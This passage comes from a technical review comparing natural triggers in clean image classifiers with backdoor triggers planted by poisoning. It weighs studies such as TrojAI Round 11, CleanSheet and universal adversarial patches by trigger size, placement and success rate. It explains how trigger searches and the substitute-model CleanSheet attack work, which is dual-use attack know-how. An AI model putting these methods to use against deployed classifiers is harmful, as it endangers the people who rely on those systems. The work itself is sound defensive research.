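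Before comparing clean and poisoned models, the team removed these cases by dropping every patch that shared a source or target class with a planted trigger. They wanted to know whether a clean model behaves as if it had a trigger, and a patch that rediscovers a planted trigger can't help answer that. After the removal, all six kinds of patch had similar success rates on clean and poisoned models.

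The rule is rather broad, since a patch may share a source class with a trigger and still be unrelated to it. It also removes patches only from the poisoned models, so it was bound to make the poisoned and clean models look more alike. But it doesn't affect the results for clean models, and tampering did not noticeably change how exposed the models were to the remaining patches. An inspector who finds a moderately successful patch in one of these models therefore learns almost nothing about whether anyone tampered with the model. This is good evidence for treating such patches as ordinary attacks.

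### The 80% limit

None of the remaining small patches on the sign succeeded more than 80% of the time, whereas the programme built its triggers to work almost 100% of the time. Reese and colleagues infer that planted triggers are "effectively a different class of attack", that the answer key was sound, and that natural vulnerabilities did not appear to distort the competition's scores.

The sentence that gives the 80% limit applies it to patches that share a source or target class with a planted trigger. That must be a slip, because the team found the recovered triggers by looking at patches above 80%. The limit makes sense only for the patches left after the removal, which the team plotted separately.

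Even then, the numbers are not quite consistent. If the 18% is a share of the patches with success rates above 80%, as the text implies, the other 82% of that group shared neither class with a planted trigger. The rule would have kept them, and they would exceed the limit. The percentages may instead refer to all small patches on the sign in poisoned models, whatever their success rate. Or the limit may apply to the median of the five attacks on each model, so a single attack could exceed it. The inconsistency affects only the poisoned models. In the clean models, which matter here, the team saw no such group of highly successful small patches.

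The experiment did not achieve its other aim, which was to find out whether the clean models most vulnerable to patches were also the ones that scanners wrongly flagged as backdoored. The team reports no such correlation, but it had little data to test for one, because in this round there was only one clean model that most scanners wrongly flagged. The team's statement about the scores therefore depends on the gap in success rates.

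### How far the gap generalises

Half of the Round 11 models were clean, but NIST did not train even those in the ordinary way. The test team wanted trojans and adversarial examples to be easy to tell apart, so they made the models as robust as they reasonably could. One method was adversarial training, whose strength varied from model to model. In an earlier round, described in NIST's *image-classification-dec2020*, NIST attacked 10% or 30% of the training batches, with an epsilon of 4, 8 or 16 steps out of 255. The Round 11 settings may have differed. Such training prepares a model for faint changes to the whole image, and Reese and colleagues note that a patch on a sign is a different kind of change, so the training may have made little difference here.

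Another part of the training is a bigger problem for the comparison. NIST also put "spurious" triggers into the clean models' training images and left the labels unchanged, so these models learned to classify signs correctly even with polygons on them. Ordinary classifiers are not trained this way. The team did not measure how well this training protects against an optimised patch, which may look quite unlike a plain polygon, but it is very unlikely to have made the clean models easier to fool. Tao and colleagues report considerably higher success rates for patches in ordinary ImageNet models.

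The injected triggers were also strong partly because NIST designed them to be. It aimed for triggers that almost never failed, and it held back models that missed its accuracy criteria. A real attacker may be less careful or may not need such reliability. Another chapter of the TrojAI report examines language models with weak planted triggers, most of which scored between 0.1 and 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. The competition had required more than 0.75. The chapter still calls these triggers backdoors, and notes that a weak trigger can be enough for an attacker who gets many chances to use it. If a planted trigger that usually fails is still a backdoor, then a success rate below 80% doesn't rule out calling a natural trigger one too.

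Each patch in the experiment also attacked images of only one source class. The comparison is fair because the planted polygons worked on one source class too, but the results provide no direct evidence about all-class triggers. Those triggers would probably have lower success rates, but the team did not test this.

The choice of source classes leaves a larger gap. The team picked five at random for each model, whereas an attacker who has the model can try all of them and keep the best. Across the 108 clean models, the team ran 540 attacks with small patches on the sign. If none exceeded 80%, and the attacks are treated as independent, then with 95% confidence this search would exceed 80% on at most about 0.6% of source classes. At that upper limit, a model with 100 classes would still have a roughly 40% chance of containing at least one class that vulnerable. The experiment is therefore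 good evidence that a typical class in these models has no highly reliable small patch, but much weaker evidence that this holds for every class in a typical model.

A measured success rate is only a lower bound, because a better search might find a stronger patch. The accidental recoveries of planted triggers help the test team's case, because they show that the search could often find a small, very reliable trigger when one existed. Its failure to find one in the clean models is therefore some evidence that they don't contain one. The strength of that evidence depends on what the reported percentages measure, which is unclear. If the 73% is a share of all attacks on classes with a planted trigger, the search missed only about a quarter of the known triggers. If it is a share of successful attacks only, the number missed is unknown. A planted trigger may also be easier to find than a natural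 one, since training has made the model respond to it strongly.

Given these limits, the result holds only for small patches on signs, in models that NIST had trained to resist similar patches. It does not support a general 80% ceiling for clean classifiers. The attacker's freedom to choose the trigger is a stronger argument for a separate class of attack than the success rate is.

Reese and colleagues concede that natural vulnerabilities, though weaker than injected triggers, can reach "concerning" success rates and may be dangerous where even a modest loss of accuracy matters. A sticker that works on half of all images would fool a model at least once in five independent attempts about 97% of the time.

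## The view that the trigger is made of the target class's own features

To tell a hummingbird from a junco, both small birds, a classifier has to use details such as the eye and beak. Liu and colleagues found a trigger in a clean ImageNet model that seems to consist of just those details. The trigger is a patch of 25 by 25 pixels, a little over 1% of a 224 by 224 image, and looks like a junco's eye and beak. With the patch in the top left corner, the model labelled 78% of hummingbird photographs as juncos.

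On this view, a model that has learned what a junco's beak looks like will treat such a beak as evidence for "junco", even in the corner of a picture of another bird. Any model that can tell the two birds apart may therefore have triggers that switch its classification in either direction. In the extreme case, a picture of a junco covers 80% of a photograph, and the model very likely classifies the photograph as "junco".

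A clean model from the TrojAI competition provides another example. Two of the invented traffic signs it classified were blue octagons that differed only in a small symbol at the centre. A scanner searching for a way to make the model mistake one sign for the other found a patch that resembled the target's symbol. The model had to learn that symbol to tell the two signs apart. A person might also misread the sign if the patch covered the original symbol.

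Liu and colleagues argue that nobody should blame the model or its maker for such triggers. In their view, users can keep the model and allow for the classes it confuses, but should discard a model that someone has tampered with. They want makers to publish figures on how similar a model's classes are. They make an exception for triggers between classes that look quite different to people, because the training data may contain some feature too often, and the maker can improve the data.

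The argument explains why the patch works, but it doesn't show that the model is sound. A person who sees a junco's beak in the corner of a hummingbird photograph still sees a hummingbird. The model has learned the right details, but it adds them up whether or not they belong to the bird in the picture.

### Why one pattern can move most images

A calculation with invented numbers shows how a single pattern can work on photographs that have little in common. Suppose that on images of other classes, the gap between the highest score and the target's score is normally distributed, with a mean of 6 and a standard deviation of 2. After the softmax, a gap of 6 makes the leading class about 400 times as probable as the target. A trigger that adds the same amount to the target's score on every image succeeds wherever that amount exceeds the gap.

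| Amount added to the target's score | Images that change to the target class |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% |
| 3 | 7% |
| 6 | 50% |
| 9 | 93% |
| 12 | 99.9% |

The trigger can work on most photographs without being tailored to any of them, as long as it contains more evidence for the target class than they contain against it. A moderate increase in the trigger's evidence raises the success rate from near zero to near 100%.

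Similar classes have closer scores before a patch is added. If "junco" trails by 4 on hummingbird photographs, a shift of 6 moves 84% of them to "junco". If it trails by 10 on truck photographs, the same shift moves 2%. So one patch can be a good class-pair trigger and a poor all-class trigger. In a real network, the shift also differs between images. If it averages 9 and varies independently with a standard deviation of 2, the success rate drops from 93% to 86%.

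Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, derive the same relationship for a linear classifier with two classes, whose images scatter normally around two opposite averages. Their main subject is planted triggers, but they begin with a clean model. If an attacker adds a trigger to images of the source class, then

attack success rate = Φ(−S − αTρ)

Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution below z standard deviations. S is the distance from the source class's average to the decision boundary, in standard deviations. α is the strength of the trigger, and T converts that strength into the same units. The alignment ρ runs from −1 to 1 and is negative when the trigger points towards the target class. In the toy calculation S is 3, and a shift of 9 makes −αTρ equal to 4.5, which again gives 93%.

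A trigger with ρ at 0 has no effect on a clean model, however strong it is, but a strong enough trigger with ρ below 0 succeeds nearly every time without any poisoning. Seddik and Seddik write of the second case that "this is not a backdoor", and they state their main results for planted triggers with ρ at 0, which only a poisoned model can respond to.

The same kind of classifier also shows why a person may not see the evidence in a trigger. When features vary independently, the classifier weights each one by the difference between the class averages divided by the variance. Suppose a coarse feature averages +10 in one class and −10 in the other, with a standard deviation of 10, while a faint feature averages +1 and −1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The faint feature's weight is then 40 times as large (1/0.25 compared with 10/100). An attacker who can make only small changes will put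 most of them into the faint feature. The resulting trigger won't look like the target class, although the model is responding to a real difference between the classes.

Researchers call a feature *non-robust* if it helps to predict the correct label on ordinary images but a small, deliberate change to the image can make it indicate the wrong one. A *robust* feature stays useful under such changes. An attacker can change a patch's pixels freely, so the patch could contain robust features, such as a beak, as well as non-robust ones. Most experiments on which kind patches mostly contain date from 2016 to 2024 and used convolutional networks, so their results may not apply to newer designs.

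### Patterns taken from clean data

If Liu and colleagues are right, pieces of real photographs of the target class should also work as triggers. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *What Do Deep Nets Learn?*, tested this on clean ResNet-50 networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They took a "canvas", such as a photograph that the network confidently assigned to the target class, and searched for the pixels that would make the network assign images of other classes to the target class when pasted onto them. This is trigger inversion with the pattern fixed in advance, so the search adjusts only the mask.

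They measured a pattern's "predictive power" by dividing the share of other images it sends to the target class by the network's accuracy on real images of that class. Patterns with 5% of the pixels had an average predictive power of about 60%. Many showed abstract but recognisable shapes, and some ImageNet patterns contained several copies of the object, such as acorns or ants. In a test on CIFAR-10, patterns with only 1% of the pixels had almost no predictive power.

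A pattern cut from a photograph of the target class will contain pieces of that class, so the results with an all-white canvas are more informative. In that test, the search could choose only where to put white pixels, but it still produced visible shapes, and their average predictive power was similar to that of the patterns cut from photographs. As the CIFAR-10 network's accuracy rose from 31% to 94% during training, the patterns changed from simple horizontal and vertical bars to detailed shapes. Zhao and colleagues infer that clean networks may have "backdoors" made of what the networks have learned about each class.

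These patterns used about four times as many pixels as the junco patch, and the VGG16 patch that Tao and colleagues found also did better while covering less than 1% of the image. The models and tasks differ, but a freely optimised pattern seems to be more effective per pixel than a real photograph, just as the toaster sticker worked better than a picture of a toaster. Such a pattern could exaggerate the features of the class, or it could also use something that real members of the class don't have.

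*Hijacking Attacks against Neural Networks by Analyzing Training Data* (Ge, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CleanSheet, an attack based on the idea that clean training data can create triggers just as poisoned data does. A model trained on poisoned images learns to associate a trigger with the target label. In the same way, a model trained on ordinary photographs of elephants learns to associate ears, tusks and a trunk with "elephant", whatever the background. An attacker who can extract those features can use them as a trigger without poisoning the training data.

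The attacker in this scheme knows part of the training data but has no access to the model. CleanSheet therefore trains several substitute models, of four different architectures, and builds the trigger while they learn:

1. After each pass through the data, the most accurate substitute becomes the teacher. The others learn from the correct labels and from the teacher's probabilities, which contain more information about each class than a bare label does.
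2. The program fits a mask and a pattern to one substitute, using almost the same formula as Neural Cleanse, then passes them to the next substitute and adjusts them again.
3. It averages the masks and patterns from all the substitutes and starts the next round from that average.

The averaging is meant to keep the features that all the substitutes share and cancel those specific to each one. Ge and colleagues use partly trained substitutes because about five passes of training are enough for them to focus on the object, and long training encourages overfitting. The triggers succeeded 97.5% of the time on average against CIFAR-100 models that the attacker had never accessed.

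This is good evidence that models trained on the same data share something a trigger can use. Ge and colleagues believe the shared part consists of robust features, by which they mostly mean features of the object rather than the background. But models can share non-robust features too. Tao and colleagues also trace natural triggers mainly to the training data, but they suspect "low-level spurious features", meaning accidental regularities that have little to do with the object. Some of a strong trigger's effect may also be specific to the individual model. When Ge and colleagues optimised a trigger directly on one ImageNet network instead of on substitutes, its success rate rose from 53.82% to 98.56%.

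### What universal perturbations contain

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested whether a network responds meaningfully to a perturbation without a photograph underneath. They gave a VGG19 the photograph alone, the perturbation alone and the sum of the two. They then compared the three lists of 1,000 class scores using the correlation coefficient, which is 1 when two lists rise and fall together and 0 when they have no linear relation.

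They first checked the measure on 1,000 pairs of ordinary photographs added together. In 445 pairs, the network gave the sum the same label as one of the two photographs, and the photograph with the higher correlation was the one whose label matched 96% of the time. They then added a universal perturbation aimed at "sea lion" to a photograph. The scores for the sum correlated strongly with those for the perturbation alone and hardly at all with those for the photograph. The network was responding to the perturbation, and the photograph acted as noise. People can also make out a sea lion in the pattern, according to *A Survey On Universal Adversarial Attack* (2021).

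By contrast, the classifier's scores for a standard perturbation, which is made for one photograph, had little to do with its scores for the photograph with the perturbation added. The perturbation apparently worked only in combination with that photograph.

If photographs are only noise to a universal perturbation, the choice of photographs used to compute it should hardly matter. Zhang and colleagues computed targeted perturbations from unrelated images, and these worked about as well as ones computed from the original training data. This supports the toy calculation's assumption that the trigger provides its own evidence, but it doesn't show that real sea lions provide the same evidence.

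Park and colleagues came closer to testing that. They used a ResNet-18 with ten broad classes, such as bird, feline and truck, and computed faint universal perturbations for each class. They then cut 64 random squares of 80 by 80 pixels from a perturbation and tested each one separately. The most successful squares looked most like the target class, although the researchers judged this by eye. They scaled the squares from L2-limited perturbations to equal strength, so a stronger signal could not explain the difference in success among those squares.

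They also shifted the perturbations horizontally and vertically. The success rate of standard perturbations fell to chance (10%) after shifts of more than eight pixels, whereas universal ones kept some of their effect. A bird's head should still be recognizable when moved a few pixels, so this result also fits the feature account.

Another of their experiments fits this view less well. They built a training set in which only the perturbations could predict the label. For each image they picked a random class, added a perturbation towards that class, and changed the label to match, so that a dog with a "bird" perturbation was labelled "bird". A new network trained on images with standard perturbations, which look like noise, reached 74.5% accuracy on ordinary photographs, but one trained on images with universal perturbations, which contain visible pieces of birds and cats, reached only 23.2%,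 against 10% for guessing.

They repeated the experiment with perturbations that had to work on different numbers of images.

| Images that each perturbation was computed on | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of the new network on ordinary photographs | 74.5% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 57.4% | 34.3% | 21.8% | 19.1% |

Most of the useful signal was gone by the time 32 images were used, while clearly recognisable shapes appeared only at about 64. Limiting the images to a single class barely helped (accuracy was 23.9%), so class-pair perturbations probably don't carry much more useful signal than all-class ones.

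A weaker version of the feature account is compatible with this result. An exaggerated bird's head may be strong evidence for "bird", yet a new network trained on it may learn little about the variety of real birds. A universal perturbation also repeats across many images, so the new network may learn to detect the pattern itself, much as a poisoned model learns a trigger. Still, the result shows that a pattern can resemble the target class while containing only a small part of what a model needs to recognise that class.

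### Dominant labels and shared boundaries

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues offered a geometric explanation for universal perturbations and for why most perturbed images received one of a few dominant labels. They drew a diagram for GoogLeNet with an arrow from each class to the label that most of its perturbed images received. The classes formed separate groups, and within each group most arrows led to one dominant label.

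They hypothesised that these labels occupy large regions of image space, which contains every possible combination of pixel values. Natural photographs fill only a tiny part of this space, but a classifier assigns a label to every point in it. If one label covers a large region, a search can reach it from many photographs, even if none of them resembles that class.

A large region doesn't by itself explain why the same change works on so many photographs. To explain this, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues studied the decision boundaries, the surfaces where one label changes to another. The smallest change that alters a photograph's label is perpendicular to the nearby boundary. If the boundaries near different photographs faced unrelated directions, the best universal perturbation would do no better than random noise and would need an L2 norm of about 20,000, ten times the limit they used.

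They collected the smallest changes that altered CaffeNet's labels for many photographs and found that a small set of directions accounted for most of them. They then mixed the 100 most important directions at random into a pattern with a norm of 2,000. This pattern changed the labels of nearly 38% of new photographs, whereas a completely random pattern of the same norm changed only 10%. Their optimised pattern reached about 85%. The decision boundaries near different photographs therefore share directions, and an attacker can exploit these even by mixing them at random.

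This finding is compatible with the feature account. In a two-class linear classifier, the boundary is flat, so the shortest route across it runs in the same direction for every photograph of a class, towards more evidence for the other class. Something similar may be true of deep networks. Park and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Jetley, Lord and Torr, which found that class-specific patterns people can't interpret both cause errors and are essential for correct classification. If so, removing the directions that an attacker exploits would also make the network less accurate.

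The two accounts disagree about why some labels dominate. If a label covers a large region of image space that contains no natural photographs, a trigger can reach it without sharing any of the class's features. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues only hypothesized that dominant labels cover large regions, and a label could also dominate because the network has learned unusually strong features for it.

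### Triggers that look like noise

Zhao and colleagues also let their search change the pixels of the canvas. On CIFAR-10, it still found parts of objects, such as a deer's antlers. On ImageNet, it found no meaningful pattern, and most of the pixels it chose were in the four corners. They explain that the search had drifted towards areas the network had learned little about, where it was easiest to push the output towards the target. This explanation is much closer to the geometric account. The freely adjusted patterns weren't necessarily more predictive than those cut from real photographs.

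A noisy appearance is weak evidence on its own, though. A pattern may carry real but faint features of the class that people can't see, as Park and colleagues' standard perturbations did. The noise may also come from the search. *Universal Soldier* (Xu, Ersoy and colleagues, 2023) shows an example in which Neural Cleanse started from random pixels and barely changed them, because it mainly adjusted the mask.

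Xu and colleagues describe the opposite problem in tampered models, where a search for the planted trigger returns a natural feature of the target class, such as the wings of an aeroplane. Neural Cleanse missed 7 of their 100 tampered CIFAR-10 models, and they believe it found class features instead of the trigger.

### What each account predicts

Tao and colleagues' suspicion about spurious features is a third explanation, because an accidental regularity in the data is neither a real part of the object nor just an effect of geometry. The three explanations lead to different expectations.

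| Question | Recognisable features of the class | Accidental regularities in the data | Large regions of image space |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which target is easiest to reach? | One that resembles the source class | One with a strong regularity in its training images | A dominant label, whatever the source class |
| What does the trigger look like? | Parts of the target class | Possibly noise | It need not resemble the target |
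| Can a new network learn the class from triggers? | Yes, at least in part | Yes, on test images with the same regularity | Hardly |
| What happens to accuracy if the model stops responding to the trigger? | It falls, especially on similar classes | It falls slightly | It should change little |

The junco patch and the octagonal signs fit the first column, though each is a single example that the researchers chose to illustrate their point. The dominant labels in GoogLeNet fit the last column better. The 23.2% accuracy in Park and colleagues' experiment is too high for patterns that contain no real features of the class, but it doesn't show whether those features are recognisable or accidental.

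Tao and colleagues retrained a clean CIFAR-10 model on images with natural patches, so that it learned to ignore them. The success rate of new patches fell from 94.99% to 26.93%, while accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 93.07% to 91.04%. The composite trigger, which covers half the image, still succeeded every time. Tao and colleagues explain that the retraining removed many low-level features that the model had overfitted to, and that the larger trigger may not depend on such features.

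Another possible explanation is that the retrained model may still use a feature such as a beak, but have learned to discount it when it appears out of place. Either way, the model lost most of its response to small patches and about two percentage points of accuracy. Liu and colleagues' claim that natural triggers are inevitable is convincing when the patch covers most of the picture or when two classes differ only in a small symbol. The claim is probably too strong for small patches when the classes differ in many other ways, and a model's maker who could have reduced the weakness bears some responsibility for it.

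## Size, placement and success rate compared

Natural triggers are as useful to an attacker as planted ones only if they are as small, as easy to place and as reliable. Tao and colleagues conclude that the two kinds are equally dangerous, while Reese and colleagues found natural triggers clearly weaker. Both conclusions rest on measurements, but the two teams attacked different models, used patches of different sizes and chose different results to report.

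### Size

Tao and colleagues first compare two ImageNet models. In a poisoned model from an earlier study of scanners, the planted trigger covers 4.6% of the image, or about 48 by 48 pixels. The natural trigger in the clean VGG16 covers 0.9% and works on 93.82% of the validation images. They consider it easier to exploit than the planted trigger because it needs a fifth of the area.

The size comparison is uneven because the search had to keep the natural trigger small, while the attacker chose the planted trigger's size. A smaller planted trigger might have worked just as well. The poisoned model may also contain a working trigger smaller than the planted one, as did the face-recognition model that Neural Cleanse scanned.

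Liu and colleagues measured the polygons planted as triggers in 276 poisoned models from Round 2 of the TrojAI competition and found sizes from 85 to 3,200 pixels. The table lists these beside other triggers, with shares calculated for an image of 224 by 224 pixels.

| Trigger | Origin | Pixels | Share of the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pixel in an ImageNet model | Planted | 1 | 0.002% |
| Smallest polygon in Round 2 | Planted | 85 | 0.2% |
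| Patch in the clean VGG16 | Natural | about 484 | 0.9% |
| Junco's eye and beak | Natural | 625 | 1.2% |
| Patch in the poisoned ImageNet model | Planted | about 2,300 | 4.6% |
| Largest polygon in Round 2 | Planted | 3,200 | 6.4% |

Both natural triggers fall well inside the size range of the planted ones, so no size limit could separate the two kinds. A limit high enough to admit the largest polygons also produces many false alarms. Liu and colleagues add that some attackers plant triggers as large as ordinary objects. Planted triggers have a clear advantage at small sizes, however, since nobody in this literature has reported a natural all-class trigger of one pixel in an ImageNet model. The researchers also picked the two natural examples as favourable illustrations, so the examples are weak evidence of how small the smallest trigger is in a typical clean model.

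The size a natural trigger needs also depends on what else the attacker wants from it. In *TnT Attacks! Universal Naturalistic Adversarial Patches Against Deep Neural Network Systems*, Doan, Xue and colleagues looked for patches that people would take for flowers. They trained a generator, a network that turns 128 random numbers into a picture, on 945 photographs of flowers. Their search then changed those numbers instead of the patch's pixels, so every candidate still looked like a flower. If a flower did not fool the classifier often enough after 20 steps, the search restarted with new random numbers.

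The patches covered 10% to 20% of the image. Four of them, found on three clean networks with 100 photographs each, made the networks assign between 94.14% and 95.13% of the whole ImageNet validation set to the patches' target classes. In a survey of 250 people, 90% judged these patches natural-looking, compared with 12% for patches made with Brown and colleagues' method.

Patches covering 2% of the image were enough once Doan and colleagues no longer required them to look like a flower. These patches made a clean Inception-V3 predict the target class 98.1% of the time, averaged over 14 targets, although the test used only 100 photographs. An older method averaged 74.1% with the same patch size and targets. So a better search method alone can raise the measured strength of a natural trigger by 24 percentage points.

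The flower patches also weaken the argument that only someone who plants a trigger can choose its appearance. An attacker can apparently choose the kind of object, but the patch must then be much larger. The attacker still can't choose a particular flower or a Post-it note in advance.

### Success rate by type of trigger

Tao and colleagues measured eleven types of natural triggers on 20 clean CIFAR-10 models. They report the figures for all-class triggers in the 2024 paper and for class-pair triggers in the 2022 version.

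| Type of trigger | What it does to the image | All-class average | Class-pair average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Pastes one pattern in one place | 88.31% | 94.52% |
| Dynamic (moving patch) | Changes the pattern and its place with the image | 83.58% | 89.22% |
| Input-aware | Changes the pattern's shape and colours with the image | 57.73% | 46.99% |
| Composite | Replaces half of the image | 99.95% | 99.96% |
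| WaNet | Bends lines slightly | 31.50% | 44.50% |
| Invisible | Adds faint noise everywhere | 95.53% | 91.22% |
| Blend | Lays a faint picture over the image | 86.39% | 94.67% |
| Reflection | Imitates a reflection in glass | 79.72% | 83.92% |
| SIG | Adds faint stripes | 68.65% | 73.45% |
| Filter | Changes the colours | 67.99% | 68.31% |
| DFST | Gives the image a sunrise style | 89.78% | 96.64% |

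These averages are higher than an attacker would get with an arbitrary target, because Tao and colleagues tried five or six target classes for each model and put only the best result in the all-class table. If a model's success rates across targets were normally distributed with a mean of 70% and a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the best of five would average about 82%.

For the moving patch, Tao and colleagues report a median success rate of 70% on most models, while the maxima average 83.58%. Their search for a frequency-space trigger failed altogether on two of five class pairs. The maximum is a fair measure of the danger, because an attacker who has the model can try every target and keep the best, but it overstates how vulnerable the average class is.

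Tao and colleagues write that class-pair patches generally succeed less often than all-class ones, yet the class-pair average in the table is six points higher. This may also be an effect of reporting maxima, if the class-pair figures are maxima too and vary more. For example, with a mean of 65% and a standard deviation of 20 points, the best of five would average about 88% (ignoring the ceiling at 100%), higher than the 82% in the previous example despite the lower mean.

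The all-class figures have another small bias. Tao and colleagues measure success over the whole test set, and a tenth of the CIFAR-10 test images already belong to the target class. If they counted those images as successes, a trigger that did nothing would score about 10%. Adjusting for this would barely change the average for patches, at about 87%, but would lower the average for warping to about 24%.

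Warping is the only type that clearly fails. Tao and colleagues' explanation, that such bends do not occur in real scenes, is plausible but untested. A weak search could produce the same result, because the program only approximates the bending, using one convolutional layer between an encoder and a decoder. However, Tao and colleagues first ran their searches on poisoned models and report that they recovered triggers with high success rates. That makes it more likely that warping triggers are really absent, though a response that training has deliberately strengthened is easier to find than a natural one.

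The composite trigger, by contrast, can cover half of the image, so the search succeeds in nearly every model. In one example, the resulting trigger resembled part of an aeroplane. A person might also label the altered image differently, so the near-perfect success rate is weak evidence that clean models contain anything like a backdoor.

A fair comparison also needs success rates for planted triggers, but Tao and colleagues did not plant any in copies of these 20 models. Planted triggers do not automatically succeed nearly every time. *BadNets* reported a 90.3% success rate for its sticker on stop signs. *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization* (2025) tested several planted attacks on CIFAR-10 and reported 73.8% for a patch, 94.1% for a blended picture and 80.4% for faint stripes. The natural versions did better for patches and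 worse for the other two. But the success of a planted trigger depends on how many images the attacker poisons and how, so these numbers can't establish whether natural or planted triggers are stronger.

### Placement

A sticker is more useful if it works anywhere in the picture. In the table above, the moving patch's success rate averages about five points lower than the fixed patch's, though the moving patch did better in 7 of the 20 models. This gap may well understate how much movement lowers success, because the moving patch had two advantages. Its pattern may also change to suit each photograph, so it is not a single sticker, and the search for it used 5,000 images instead of 100.

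Doan and colleagues took one flower patch made for the lower right corner of the image and moved it to eight other positions, including the centre. On the full ImageNet validation set, it reached its target class, "conch", between 91.76% and 96.52% of the time. The patch did slightly worse in the centre than in its original corner, so covering the main object can't explain its success. Ordinary flowers of about the same size had much less effect. On a sample of 1,000 photographs, 256 random flower pictures raised the share of wrong labels of any kind from 21.1% to 30.5% on average.

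This patch's robustness to changes of location is well supported, but only for one target class and one network, and the patch is large. Kimhi and colleagues found a much stronger effect of location with smaller patches. For their benchmark, PatchMap, they pasted ten ready-made patches, each designed for a target class such as "plate" or "electric guitar", onto ImageNet photographs at positions two pixels apart. They did not adapt the patches to the network, a standard ResNet-50, and they counted any change from a correct label to a wrong one as a success. The figures for random positions below come from a separate test in the same paper.

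| Patch | Size in pixels | Random position | Best position for each image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plate | 50 by 50 | 39% | 84% |
| Plate | 25 by 25 | 19% | 79% |
| Electric guitar | 50 by 50 | 32% | 94% |
| Electric guitar | 25 by 25 | 19% | 82% |

A patch of 10 by 10 pixels, which covers 0.2% of the image (the paper mistakenly gives 2%), fooled the network in at least one position on about 70% of the photographs. But the last column assumes an attacker with thousands of attempts per photograph, so an image counts as a success even if the patch works in only one position. Some photographs are also so close to a decision boundary that almost any disturbance will change their label. Kimhi and colleagues report no results for a plain black patch, so it is unclear how many of the successes come from just covering an important detail.

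In another test, a more realistic attacker used a separate program to find the main object and covered as much of it as possible. With the large plate patch, this raised success on the ResNet-50 from 39% to 46%. Location matters, but this way of choosing it gained far less than trying every position.

The benchmark is probably less complete than Kimhi and colleagues suggest. Its design allows about 19 billion placements, of which they ran about 110 million. They attribute the difference to efficient processing and to skipping positions where the patch would leave the frame, but skipping those positions could exclude only a minority of placements. The maps presumably come from a small share of the photographs or patches.

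The results from the two studies are easier to reconcile if a patch must add a certain amount to the target's score to change a label. In the toy calculation of the previous section, a patch that adds 12 changes 99.9% of images, and one that adds 6 changes 50%. If a bad position takes 1 away from either patch, the stronger one still changes 99.4%, but the weaker one drops to 31%. A large patch optimised for the network can lose some of its effect and still change most labels, whereas a small ready-made one can't. This is only a possible explanation, since nobody has tested both kinds of patch in different positions in the same model.

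Planted triggers do not automatically work in every position either. *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack* (2020) shows that if the attacker always stamped the trigger in the same corner of the training images, a slight change in its position or appearance can sharply reduce its success. *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (2021) reports the same effect. A defender can exploit this by flipping or scaling every image before classifying it. The attacker can respond by applying such transformations to the poisoned training images, so that the model learns to react to the trigger in many positions.

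How freely an attacker can place a backdoor trigger or a patch against a clean model depends largely on whether they prepared for changes in position. Brown and colleagues drew a random location at every step of their search for a patch, and Doan and colleagues note that an older kind of patch can lose much of its effect when shifted slightly. An attacker who poisons the data must plan for movement before training begins, but one who attacks a clean model can run a new search whenever the camera angle changes.

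### Why the two studies disagree

Tao and colleagues tested whether a natural trigger was at least as small as a planted one. Reese and colleagues fixed the size and tested whether the natural trigger was as reliable as the planted one. The same clean model could pass the first test but fail the second. Their experiments also differed in several other ways.

| | Tao and colleagues: patches on CIFAR-10 | Reese and colleagues: patches on Round 11 |
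|---|---|---|
| Figure reported | Best of 5 or 6 target classes | Median and maximum of 5 attacks on random source classes |
| Images attacked | All classes, with class pairs separately | One source class at a time |
| Position | Wherever the search puts the patch | Top right corner, or on the sign |
| Size | Up to about 6% of the image | 5–15% of the sign, for patches like the planted polygons |
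| Effects added after the patch | None described | The same as in training, including rain and fog |
| Training of the clean models | Ordinary | Adversarial training of varying strength, and polygons with correct labels |

The evidence is best for patch size. In the Round 11 models, large background patches did consistently well, while small ones usually failed. In both studies, fairly large patches easily fooled clean models, and the results differ mainly for small ones. On a sign that fills a tenth of the picture, the patches that Reese and colleagues compared with planted polygons would cover only 0.5% to 1.5% of the image. The clean VGG16 is the clearest counterexample at about that size, but it is one model with one target class.

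**The choice of result** also seems to matter, since the median and maximum for moving patches differ by about 14 points. Reese and colleagues seem to say that the 80% limit in Round 11 applies to every attack. If so, even their best attacks on clean models stayed below it, and the choice of result can't explain the whole disagreement. If the limit applies to the medians, a few clean models may have had patches as good as those on CIFAR-10. Reese and colleagues' search may also have had an advantage, since it apparently didn't have to aim at a target class chosen in advance.

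The distinction between all-class and class-pair triggers probably does not explain the difference in success rates. Tao and colleagues obtained higher rates with all-class patches, even though these are harder to make because they have to work on a greater variety of images. In their own figures, the class-pair average is higher than the all-class average for nine of the eleven types. However, a random pair of classes can be difficult, and picking the best of a few pairs hides this.

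Being free to choose the position plausibly helped Tao and colleagues. Their search could place the changed pixels wherever the model was most sensitive, whereas the TrojAI test team chose each patch's position in advance. The PatchMap results suggest that position matters for small patches, but they include errors of any kind, so they can't show how much position matters for consistently producing one label.

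Rain, fog and other effects should make an attack harder, because the same patch must work under all of them. Reese and colleagues did not run the attack without these effects, so we can only guess how much harder they make it. Large patches can work under varied conditions, since Doan and colleagues printed theirs and fooled the classifier in more than 90% of video frames. There is no comparable result for patches that cover 1% of a picture.

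Adversarial training may have protected the Round 11 models. In a test separate from the PatchMap benchmark, Kimhi and colleagues compared a standard ResNet-50 with an adversarially trained one. At random positions, the large plate patch had a success rate of 39% on the standard network and 36% on the adversarially trained one, while the smaller version fell from 19% to 11%. The other two patches tested also lost a larger share of their success at the smaller size. This would fit the Round 11 results, where small patches were weak. However, Kimhi and colleagues did not re-optimise the patches for the adversarially trained network, and an attacker who did might regain much of the lost success. Tao and colleagues searched adversarially trained networks directly and still found patches with success rates above 70% when the training was mild.

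The correctly labelled polygons in the clean models' training data may be just as important, though nobody has measured their effect. When Tao and colleagues retrained a model to ignore natural patches, new ones became much less successful. They retrained it on optimised patches, which prepare a model much better than plain polygons do, so the effect in Round 11 was probably smaller.

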